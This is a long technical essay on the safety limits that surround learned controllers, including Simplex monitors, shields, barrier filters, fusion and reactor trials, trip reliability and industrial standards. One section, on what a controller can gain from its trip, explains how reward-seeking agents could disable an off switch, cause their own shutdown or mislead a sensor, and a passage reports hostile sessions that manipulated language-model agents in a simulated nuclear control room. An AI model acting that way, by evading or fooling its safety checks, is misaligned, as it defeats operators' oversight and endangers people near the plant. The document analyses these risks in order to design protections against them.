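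Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright by swinging a horizontal arm. Their learned controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in a simulator. Their trusted controller multiplied each of four measurements (two angles and two speeds) by a fixed number and added the results. The switching works like this:

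1. Every two milliseconds, the monitor combines the four measurements into an instability index. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and still, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the trusted controller can recover.
2. While the index is below 1, the learned controller drives the motor.
3. If the index reaches 1, or the network's output arrives late, the monitor gives the motor to the trusted controller.
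4. The trusted controller brings the pendulum back towards balance.
5. The learned controller takes over again only when the index has fallen below 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The index depends only on the pendulum and the trusted controller, so engineers can replace the learned controller without repeating the analysis. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the learned controller began to lose control of it, the monitor switched to the trusted controller, and the pendulum recovered.

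A single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum past the point of recovery between two checks. A stricter monitor would predict the next state before allowing the command. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time, and say the problem never occurred in their tests. They also varied the simulator's parameters by 5% and found that the trusted controller recovered from every state they sampled at the edge of the region, but sampling can't rule out exceptions.

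The two controllers and the monitor also share one chip. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, blocks the neural network's access to the motor and sensors. A fault in the chip or the hypervisor could still disable both controllers and the monitor. Separate computers would remove that weakness, but their added size, weight and power consumption may be too much for a small robot.

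A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the monitor switch earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address this for mobile robots by preparing several trusted controllers and working out the region for the current conditions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates in real time which states the machine could reach next. Both approaches let the learned controller do more, but they add complexity to a monitor that was trusted because it was simple.

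### How early a limit must act

Every switching rule has to act while recovery is still possible. How hard that is to arrange depends on the machine.

Suppose a learned controller fills a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres at 0.5 cubic metres a second. The water rises 0.5/10 = 0.05 metres each second. If the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, the water can rise another 20 × 0.05 = 1 metre after the trip, so the trip has to act one metre below the brim. This figure is cautious because it assumes full flow until the valve has closed. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, the water would rise only half a metre.

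A float switch can enforce this limit by cutting the current that holds the valve open against a spring. The spring then shuts the valve, which leaves the tank in a safe state. The designer needs to know the largest flow that the pump and pipe can deliver, but not what commands the controller might send.

Now suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle. If the brakes take t seconds to respond and then slow the vehicle at a constant rate a, a vehicle moving at speed v stops in a distance of

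vt + v²/(2a)

With a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the distances are:

| Speed | Before the brakes act | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

The monitor has to compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with a limit that depends on speed. A fixed limit of 50 metres would be safe up to 20 metres per second, but it would prevent a vehicle at walking pace from approaching a loading bay. A designer could approximate a speed-dependent limit with relays, for instance by setting it to 5 metres below 5 metres per second and 50 metres above that, with a governor that caps the speed at 20 metres per second. At 6 metres per second, however, the vehicle would have to stay 50 metres from an obstacle when less than 7 metres would be enough.

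The braking rate also changes with road conditions. If rain halves that rate, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 90 metres instead of 50. Even a relay version would almost certainly have firmware in the laser or radar sensor that measures the distance.

Hardwired logic therefore suits a limit on one directly measured quantity, when the plant can tolerate a fixed worst-case margin and a single action leads to a safe state. Software is usually necessary when the limit depends on several measurements together, when the monitor has to predict what happens next, or when the right response varies. The pendulum needs software because its index combines four measurements.

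### Filtering each command

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely for a while. A filter leaves it in charge and changes only the commands that would be unsafe.

For a controller that chooses from a list of actions, the filter is called a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to build one. A program calculates the risk of every action in every state, using a safety property, such as "never enter the lava", and a model of the environment that gives the probability of each action's outcomes. During operation, the shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold, and the learning agent chooses from the rest. In a simulated grid with slippery floors near lava, shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% rarely slipped into the lava and earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward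 but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

For continuous commands, such as a motor voltage, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives a version for a controller that acts in discrete steps. A command u is allowed in state x only if

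h(f̂(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

Here f̂(x, u) is the next state predicted by a model of the machine, c is a margin for the model's errors, and γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The predicted distance from danger, minus the margin, must be at least a fixed fraction of the present distance. The machine stays in the safe region if it starts there and c is large enough to cover the errors. The filter picks the allowed command closest to the one the controller requested.

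Suppose the tank has a throttle valve that responds quickly, and let h be the distance in metres from the water to a mark it must not pass. With one-second steps, γ = 0.1 and no margin, the water may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance each second:

- Two metres below the mark, it may rise by 20 centimetres in the next second. Full flow raises it by only 5, so the filter changes nothing.
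- Thirty centimetres below the mark, it may rise by only 3 centimetres, so the filter reduces the flow from 0.5 to 0.3 cubic metres a second.
- With a margin c of 1 centimetre, the flow at that point drops to 0.2, and it stops altogether 10 centimetres below the mark.

This is gentler than a float switch, which does nothing until the water reaches it and then shuts the valve. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more abruptly. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) note that another established kind of filter, which uses a precalculated safe region, typically acts only at the region's edge. They add a parameter like γ to make that filter act earlier.

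To intervene this gently, the filter needs a continuous reading, a model and a calculation at every step, and each of these can be wrong.

### Wrong models and noisy sensors

A filter can remove violations with almost no loss of performance when its model is accurate. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated cart had to balance a pole. Without a filter, the learned controller was outside its safety limits in 23% of steps. With one, it was never outside them, and its average score was 88.6, compared with 88.5 without the filter. Penalising violations during training instead left the rate at 22% and lowered the average score to 54. Each result comes from only three training runs. Across the test environments, the error in the filter's model was the main predictor of how well the filter worked.

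*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests a wrong model directly. A planner steered around obstacles at 4 metres per second in 16 layouts, while the planner and filter both relied on models built for a friction of 1.0. The researchers lowered the real friction without telling either of them:

| Friction | Unsafe layouts, planner alone | Unsafe layouts, with filter | Goals reached, planner alone | Goals reached, with filter |
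|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter improved safety and performance, and its advantage grew as the model became less accurate. It had to relax its safety condition in about 1% of steps, compared with 0.16% when the friction matched. With only 16 layouts, the safety difference at the lower friction could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The result is encouraging for moderate errors, but the one unsafe layout shows that the filter's protection, unlike a float switch's, depends on the model.

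*The Space-Time Transform* (2026) tested safety filters with noise added to the position and speed readings. Standard barrier filters stayed safe only 64% of the time. Adding a buffer around the obstacle raised this to 100%, but the commands then swung back and forth between their highest and lowest values, which could wear out a real actuator. A filter that smoothed the signals over time also reached 100%, with over 99% less of this chatter. A different smoothing method delayed the start of hard braking and stayed safe 92% of the time. Ripples can cause similar chatter in a float switch, unless it must be reset by hand after it trips.

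Shields have a similar weakness when their probabilities are estimated from limited data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields built as if these estimates were exact often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. Shields built for the worst case consistent with the data met that level, but agents using them earned lower rewards until more data was available.

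A shield can also keep updating its model while the agent learns. The shields in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this, and in most environments they allowed about as many violations as shields that had the true model from the start. The agent's reward dropped when the shield first changed, after about 1,000 episodes, and then recovered. But a shield that keeps changing is not a fixed limit, and an engineer would have to check it again after each update.

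### Learned control of fusion plasma

Tokamaks have become the main test bed for learned controllers. These experimental fusion machines use magnets to hold a hot, electrically charged gas (plasma) in a ring. The plasma can escape within milliseconds, so the controller has to be fast.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, let a neural network control all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak, at 10,000 commands a second. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed over to the network at a set time. In a basic test, the network kept the plasma's boundary within about 0.75 centimetres of its target on average. The researchers trained it to respect operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, by ending a simulated run with a large penalty whenever it broke one. This training makes violations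 less likely but, unlike a trip, does not prevent them.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reported similar control of 18 coils on DIII-D, an American tokamak, at 4,000 commands a second. The better controllers held the plasma's shape to within 1.5 centimetres and its centre to within 1 centimetre. Each command had a fixed range, matched to what the power supply could deliver, which limited the voltage on a coil but not the position of the plasma. In one experiment with more heating than the reference case, the network used 15% less total coil current and the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

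DIII-D has since run five experiments with PACMAN, a common software framework for machine-learning controllers. PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, according to one of its developers quoted in SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), ordinary software provides the protection. PACMAN checks its inputs for errors and does not run a model if an essential measurement is missing. It then sends its requests to lower-level programs, which can reject those for more heating power than their configured limits allow. DIII-D treats this separation into levels as a design principle but does not enforce it, and some of its other programs cross levels.

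*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a time limit on a learned controller at a Chinese tokamak. The controller held the plasma's height in more than ten experiments, but only during a preset window, and the machine's normal control system took over outside it. The learned controller was typically accurate to between 1 and 5 millimetres, about as good as the conventional one, and used less coil voltage. In one experiment, the window extended into the phase when the plasma current was falling. The controller's model did not match that phase, and the plasma began to drift and oscillate.

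*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev et al., 2026) lists five tokamaks for which researchers have demonstrated learned magnetic control. These machines tolerate mistakes fairly well. On EXL-50U, 95 of 251 earlier experiments ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Disruptions can put severe loads on the structure, but a research team can plan for them in a way that a chemical plant operator cannot plan for explosions.

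### Cooling plants, robots and aircraft

Data-centre cooling is slower and more forgiving. Google reported in 2016 that a neural network's recommendations had cut its cooling energy by 40%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a 2025 result in which learned control saved 14–21% of energy in a working data centre.

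The survey describes in more detail two commercial buildings where a learned controller ran the chillers in live trials in 2022, making a decision every five minutes. The limits were in software. The controller could guarantee limits on its own commands because it never considered commands outside them, but it could only predict whether future sensor readings, such as water temperatures, would stay within bounds. A chiller's pressure cut-out remains useful if such a prediction is wrong.

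*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that correcting unsafe commands after the controller issued them reduced overheating far more than penalising overheating during training, which matches the result with the balancing cart. The review also finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the development of algorithms. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a cautious way to deploy controllers for liquid cooling. Developers would first add software guardrails in simulation and test the controller with real hardware. They would then run it in "shadow mode", where it reads live data but its commands are only logged, before letting it control a non-critical part of the plant.

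The limits in robots are usually software too, because they resemble the stopping-distance example. Nesti and colleagues also put their Simplex system on a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor using a laser scanner and a camera. The isolated safety software read the scanner and was the only software with access to the motors, so the neural network could only propose speeds and turns. Only the network's side of the computer had an internet connection.

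Aircraft designers use runtime assurance around human pilots as well as experimental software. The F-16 fighter has a system that predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot is not reacting, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. A relay could not do this because the limit depends on the aircraft's speed, attitude and position together. *GURU* (2026) traces how researchers have applied the Simplex pattern to flight control and spacecraft. It extends the pattern to teams of AI agents, with a verified collision-avoidance program as one of the trusted fallbacks.

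### A learned controller on a research reactor

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* announced a trial on PUR-1, a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia calculated movements for one auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor over a network. The team first used an ordinary feedback loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model. The system corrected small fluctuations to hold the power steady without anyone on site moving a rod by hand.

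The reactor's own safety systems could override the learned controller throughout. These systems are digital rather than relay-based. Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License* reports that the American regulator licensed the reactor's fully digital instrumentation and control system in 2019. One design criterion given in Ray's *Designing a Digital Control System* (2016) was that the control rods must be fully inserted less than a second after a trip signal. The learned controller therefore worked within a limit enforced by a separate, licensed system, as the heater's controller does with its thermostat.

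This is further than most learned reactor control has gone. The controllers in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, were tested only in simulation, where they handled noisy power readings better than a conventional controller. But PUR-1 is an easy case, because it normally runs at about one kilowatt, less than an electric kettle uses. Neither the laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) mentions a trip during the trial. The trial is evidence that a learned controller can run alongside a reactor's protection system, but it did not test whether that system would stop a dangerous command.

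## Whether the case for hardwired cut-outs holds for learned controllers

The engineers at PUR-1 could let a learned model move a control rod without knowing how it chose each movement, because a separate system could shut the reactor down. The same reasoning works for any learned controller if five premises hold:

1. The harm shows in a few quantities that sensors can measure.
2. The machine has a safe state.
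3. The trip is independent of the controller.
4. Demands are rare.
5. The controller does not act on the trip itself, for instance by misleading its sensor.

If they all hold, it does not matter whether the controller is opaque, meaning that nobody can work out from its inner numbers what it will do. The engineer can calculate the accident rate from how often demands come, how often the trip fails and how often somebody tests it, without looking inside the controller.

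Using a learned controller makes little difference to the safe state or to independence, since an engineer can check both without knowing how the controller works. A new risk is that engineers may set the trip limit with the same simulator that trained the controller. An error in that simulator could then both teach the controller to overheat the tank and make the limit too high.

### How often the controller reaches the limit

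The relay trip described earlier fails dangerously 2 times in 10 million hours, or 0.00175 times a year, and a technician tests it once a year. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.00088. With one demand every ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.00088, or about 9 in 100,000 a year.

With weekly demands, the same multiplication gives 52 × 0.00088, or one accident every 22 years. That can't be right, because the trip itself fails only about once in 570 years and there is no accident unless it has failed. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula that covers both cases for a single trip:

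H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here H is the accident rate, λ the trip's dangerous failure rate, D the demand rate and T the time between tests.

| Demands | Simple multiplication | King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 9 in 100,000 a year | 9 in 100,000 a year |
| Once a year | 9 in 10,000 a year | 7 in 10,000 a year |
| Once a week | 456 in 10,000 a year | 18 in 10,000 a year |

A relay that fails at a random moment goes undetected for six months on average before the yearly test reveals the fault. If demands come once in ten years, the chance of one arriving in those months is only about one in twenty, so the technician usually replaces the relay before it is needed. If demands come weekly, the next one arrives within days, and almost every failure of the trip leads to an accident. The accident rate is then about twenty times higher and has reached its upper limit, the trip's own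 failure rate.

Testing also becomes less useful as demands become more frequent. Monthly tests cut the accident rate to a twelfth if demands are rare, but by less than a quarter if demands are weekly.

Designers can misjudge the demand rate even with ordinary controllers. King describes an oil and gas project team that expected rare demands on a high-pressure trip, until staff with experience of similar plants estimated about 22 a year. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that assuming at most one demand a year also means assuming that the machine and its control system fail dangerously at most once a year. That assumption is harder to support when the controller is opaque.

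A learned controller may place more demands on the cut-out than a conventional one because it optimises. If a hotter tank earns more reward, optimising favours running the tank as hot as possible. Suppose the tank's highest daily temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the controller raises the average peak from 86.5 °C to 88.9 °C, the tank goes from reaching the 90 °C limit about once in ten years to reaching it about once a week.

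Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a learner that must keep some quantity, such as time spent in a risky area, within a limit that the most rewarding behaviour would exceed. The best permitted behaviour then reaches the limit exactly, because a learner below it could mix in a little of the more rewarding behaviour, get more reward and still stay within the limit. The theorem concerns an average over many runs, so it doesn't prove that a controller will hold a tank just below 90 °C, but it does show why an optimiser would get less reward by leaving a safety margin.

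A controller's behaviour also depends on how the limit is applied during training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers for a simulated drone behind a filter that corrected unsafe commands. With a light penalty for each correction, the controller scored 213 out of 250 with the filter and only 11 without it. With a penalty a hundred times heavier, it scored 211 both with and without the filter, but still broke the limits without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) similarly found that a controller trained with the filter it will later run under learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

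A learned controller can depend heavily on its safety filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) found that robots trained behind a filter with a common learning method collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The filter had turned many different unsafe commands into the same safe movement, so training credited the unsafe commands with the good result. It had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had never practised escaping them. A different training method, which learned only from the corrected movements and copied the filter's responses to invented near-collisions, led to no collisions in 1,800 episodes.

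A learned controller is less likely to come to depend on a trip than on a filter, because a trip stops production and so reduces the controller's reward. But a good record while the limit is working is poor evidence of how the controller would behave without it, as was the case with the Therac-20's software.

One way for an owner to respond to the uncertainty about demands is to count them. By the formula used earlier for relays, 46 machine-years without a demand give 99% confidence that demands come less than once in ten years. A fleet of 46 identical machines can accumulate that in a year, but the count restarts whenever the controller is retrained.

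The other is to assume that demands are constant. The accident rate is then 18 in 10,000 a year whatever the controller does, so this version of the guarantee requires no knowledge of the controller. Adding a second channel can restore most of the lost protection. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, suggest giving credit for successful responses to demands as well as for regular tests. If someone checks after every weekly trip that both channels acted, a dead channel will rarely go unnoticed long enough for the other to fail as well. The remaining accidents come mostly from failures shared by both channels. If those are 5% of all failures, the accident rate falls to about 9 in 100,000 a year, the same as for a single channel with rare demands. This assumes that weekly trips do not wear out the equipment, though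 Lundteigen and colleagues warn that very frequent testing can.

### Damage with every reading normal

Even a trip that works perfectly cannot prevent harm that its sensor does not detect. Suppose the water heater's contactor lasts for a million operations. A controller that switches it every ten minutes wears it out in 19 years. One that has learned to hold the temperature very steady by switching every ten seconds wears it out in about four months, and the temperature never goes near 90 °C. In this case, a designer who anticipates the wear can turn the hazard into a threshold by adding a timer relay that enforces a minimum interval between operations.

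Dangerous sequences are harder to block than dangerous single actions. In a chemical plant, opening either of two valves alone may be harmless, while opening them in the wrong order mixes liquids that react. An interlock can keep one valve shut until the other has closed and the tank is empty. But a plant with 20 valves has about 1.9 million ways to operate five of them in order, so engineers can only block the sequences they have identified as dangerous. They can read a conventional sequence program to see which orders it will produce, but they can't do that with a learned controller, so its opacity matters even if the trip works perfectly.

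Measuring the consequence instead of the action usually helps. A pressure trip on the tank responds to a reaction whatever sequence of actions caused it, as long as the pressure rises slowly enough for the trip to act. If a batch of medicine has the wrong composition but a normal temperature and pressure, no such measurement is available, at least until a laboratory analyses the batch.

### Language models that command plant

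Language models have begun to issue commands to physical equipment. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California that produces X-rays for research, has deployed a control system driven by a language model. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that respond to events in a factory by generating commands for its machines. The agents in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) performed nearly as well as conventional feedback control in structured tests.

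A cut-out treats these agents like any other controller, and it is much faster than a model that takes seconds or minutes to reply.

The most informative test so far is in Alhazmi's (2026) *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. Language models supervised a simulated chemical plant during disturbances and changes of product. A model could change the targets of the ordinary control loops within set ranges, switch on prepared corrective functions, run approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing, but it could not move a valve directly. A separate program checked each proposal, in some cases by simulating the next six hours. The plant's trips, such as the one at a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa, stayed in place beneath both the model and the checking program.

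Without a supervisor, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 episodes. It never tripped under Claude Sonnet-5 set to reason at length, or under the plant's expert-designed advanced control. The model was more cautious than the advanced control. In the serious disturbances, its pressure peaks averaged 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 kPa, and it fed in about 19% less of one reactant. So an AI supervisor can reduce how often the interlock has to act, but whether it does depends on the priorities its designers give it. This model's instructions put safety ahead of output.

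By the test formula, 39 episodes without a trip give 99% confidence only that fewer than about one in nine such disturbances would end in a trip, and the 39 were not a random sample of the disturbances a real plant meets. A plain table of rules kept the plant within its limits just as well, which suggests that much of the success came from the prepared corrective functions. The model was clearly better at diagnosis. It identified the cause in all 15 serious disturbances, while the rules identified it in 2.

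Across all four model configurations, 3 of 156 episodes ended in a trip. In two of them, GLM-5.2 made a series of changes that each passed the checks but together pushed the level in a vessel past its limit. One of those disturbances would have settled by itself. The checks assessed each action separately and did not catch the trend, whereas the level trip responded to the level itself. This is good evidence for keeping a trip on the physical quantity even when software checks every command. However, the simulated trips read the true state of the plant and never failed, so the experiment did not test what happens when a trip fails when it is needed.

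In Alhazmi's study, the model also performed poorly in one case where every safety reading was normal. In an early version, the summary sent to the model omitted how far the product was from its target composition. When the target changed, the model did nothing in all three runs of one scenario, and the composition settled 13.6 percentage points from the target. No safety trip would have caught this, but adding the missing figure to the summary fixed it.

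Some agents affect a plant only by advising its operators. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language model that reads 31 measurements from a test rig and recommends control steps, such as moving a rod by 5% and then waiting 30 seconds. *NuHF Claw* (2026) also proposes an advisory role for agents in nuclear control rooms, behind strict safety gates. A hardwired trip still acts if an operator follows bad advice and causes overheating, but it does not help if the advice is to bypass the trip. Operators who already find an interlock annoying may be easily persuaded to do so.

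Outsiders may also try to manipulate the agent. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that 8.7% to 12.1% of hostile sessions caused smaller language models running a simulated nuclear control room to lose a critical safety function. An agent that reads outside messages should therefore have no authority over bypasses, either directly or through work orders to technicians.

### What a controller can gain from the trip

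A controller that earns reward only while it runs loses reward whenever somebody stops it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the robot if it is outside and bring it in. Working outside therefore earns only about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would prefer it to fetch boxes.

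This robot has done nothing to its off switch, but disabling the switch, if it could, would also bring the reward for outside work back up to 1. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one that offers this choice. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables its interruptions, and it earns the highest reward by doing so.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it finally learns to do. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates of future reward. After each action, two standard methods move the estimate for that action towards:

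- Q-learning: r + γ × (the value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the next action actually taken)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action that someone forces on the agent. Q-learning always updates its estimates using the best action instead of the forced one, so the interruption does not affect them. Sarsa uses the forced action and learns that places where people interrupt it are worth less. A small change fixes this by having Sarsa use the action it would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same can be done for methods that adjust the controller's behaviour directly, which include many modern ones.

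The proofs in "Safely Interruptible Agents" do not carry over neatly to a hardwired trip, because they require the agent to keep exploring every situation. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail to happen during learning, with a probability that shrinks over time, whereas a working trip acts every time from the first day.

Safe interruptibility also conflicts with the premise that demands on the trip will be rare. A controller that learns from its trips will keep away from the limit, as the owner wants, but it also has an incentive to disable the trip. A safely interruptible controller has no such incentive, but it behaves as if no trip will ever happen again, so being tripped does not teach it to keep away from the limit. The best solution is probably to penalise high temperatures directly in the reward, so that the controller learns to avoid them without learning anything from the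 trip.

Reward can also favour causing a trip. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that an agent may try to get itself switched off. Doing so increases its total reward if it expects more penalties than rewards from carrying on. Suppose a controller loses one point for every minute that a product is out of specification, and a trip ends the run without penalty. If a disturbance will take 30 minutes to correct, causing a trip avoids a 30-point loss. Each such trip is safe if the relay works, but it places another demand on the relay.

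The remaining way for a controller to defeat the cut-out is to mislead its sensor, which requires no wired connection between them. If the heater's controller also runs a cold-water inlet beside the thermostat, a learned controller might open the inlet so that it can heat the rest of the tank for longer. It could learn to do this without any model of the thermostat, because trial and error favours actions that increase reward. The wiring would still pass every check for independence, so a designer should place the sensor where nothing the controller operates can cool it separately from the rest of the tank, or add a trip on a different quantity, such as pressure.

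The evidence for these incentives comes from proofs and toy environments, so it shows what a learner could gain but not how often an industrial controller would find a way to gain it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) argues that simple remedies, such as pausing learning during an interruption, will not be enough for agents with sophisticated senses and abilities. Hardwiring has an advantage here because a controller with no physical means of affecting the trip can't disable it, however much reward that would bring. An engineer can check for such means without having to work out what the controller has learned.

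### Where opacity strengthens the case, and where it weakens it

People who favour hardware limits can argue that the opacity of learned controllers makes these limits more necessary. Code analysis and proofs give much less assurance for a large neural network than for a conventional program, so more of the assurance has to come from outside the network. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that standard reinforcement-learning methods do not guarantee that a controller will respect operating limits. Outer limits also need not make the controller worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner behind a filter that blocks every violation and nothing else still reaches the best safe behaviour in the long run. A fixed thermostat is cruder than that ideal filter, but in a water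 heater it rules out only a few degrees of safe temperature.

The opposing argument is that a cut-out gives false comfort when the hazard is not a threshold. The thermostat keeps the tank from boiling but does nothing about the worn contactor, the wrong mixing order or the bad advice. The controller's opacity is also most troublesome for these hazards, because nobody can list what it might do. An owner who has paid for a certified cut-out may stop looking for them, and a regulator may approve the machine because it is protected against the one hazard everybody already understood.

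I find no real contradiction between these arguments, since they apply to different hazards.

The case for a hardwired cut-out is very strong when the danger is a bursting vessel, but weak when it is a faulty batch of medicine.

Many designers therefore combine several kinds of limits. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes ways to recover from a fault and a separate validator checks every proposal before it reaches the plant. The system in *From Detection to Action* (2026) checks proposals against interlocks, operating limits and the physics of the process, and falls back on a safe action if no acceptable plan emerges. Like the Simplex monitors and shields described earlier, these computed checks can handle sequences and limits that depend on several measurements.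 Hardwired trips remain beneath them for the few quantities that can reach lethal levels.

A software limit can also make demands on the hardwired trip rare again. Suppose the learned controller pushes the tank towards 90 °C every week, and a software limit at 87 °C stops it 99 times in 100. Demands on the trip then fall to about one every two years, and the accident rate falls from 18 to 4 in 10,000 a year. If the software limit works 999 times in 1,000, the accident rate is below 5 in 100,000 a year. Engineers can demonstrate the first success rate with a few hundred realistic tests and the second with a few thousand, so nobody has to claim that the software is extremely reliable.

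This calculation assumes that the software limit's failures are scattered. But a frozen reading or a bad update could disable it permanently, and every later push would then reach the relay. The relay should therefore stay tripped until someone has found out why the software limit did not act first.

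## What standards and regulators require when AI controls machinery

No general rule requires owners to back up a learned controller's software limits with a relay, although doing so is sensible engineering. European machinery law is binding, but it lets manufacturers choose the technology. International safety standards are recommendations, although laws and contracts often make them hard to ignore. Security agencies and nuclear regulators have mostly offered advice on AI.

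### How programmable devices entered the emergency stop

An emergency stop is a trip that a person starts, usually by hitting a red button. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, required a stop that cut the power immediately to use only hardwired electromechanical parts. The stop could not depend on electronic logic or on a command sent over a network. If the machine had to brake under power first, electronics could manage the braking, but electromechanical parts had to cut the power afterward.

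Before IEC 61508, engineers had no widely agreed way to show that a program would work when somebody pressed the button. This general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems appeared between 1998 and 2000 and provided a method. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only on rare demands, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and SIL 4 means a pfd between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Each level has its own recommended design and testing techniques. Manufacturers built safety-rated controllers to the standard, and independent bodies certified them. On a long production line, one such controller could replace dozens of relay circuits and show which button someone had pressed.

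In 2002 the American machinery standard, NFPA 79, began to allow programmable systems for emergency stops if a testing body had listed them for that use, though electromechanical parts still had to remove the power. The 2005 edition of IEC 60204-1 dropped its general requirement that emergency stops use electromechanical parts. Safety signals can now travel over ordinary networks, even wireless ones. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a protocol that numbers each message, adds a checksum and sets a time limit, so the receiver can detect a lost or damaged message.

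Standards bodies admitted programs once engineers had a method for assessing them, so this is a precedent for admitting learned components only if they can be assessed too. An emergency-stop program is easy to assess because its specification is little more than "button pressed, power off". A learned component often has no such specification. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so rigorous development techniques are not enough to assure it.

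Relays and ordinary programs can read a button without a neural network, but they are bad at tasks such as recognising a person in a camera image before a robot arm reaches them. Those tasks create the pressure to allow learned components.

### From "not recommended" to three classes

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, marks AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that this is because AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, predictable, testable and simple enough to understand. The paper finds similar limits in standards for rail, process plants and machinery, and describes AI as banned from the most critical software in nuclear plants and aircraft. The only safety standard its authors knew of that allowed AI was ISO 26262, the standard for cars, and only because it did not mention AI.

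IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" for correcting faults but does not ban it. A developer who uses it for this purpose has to justify the choice to the assessor.

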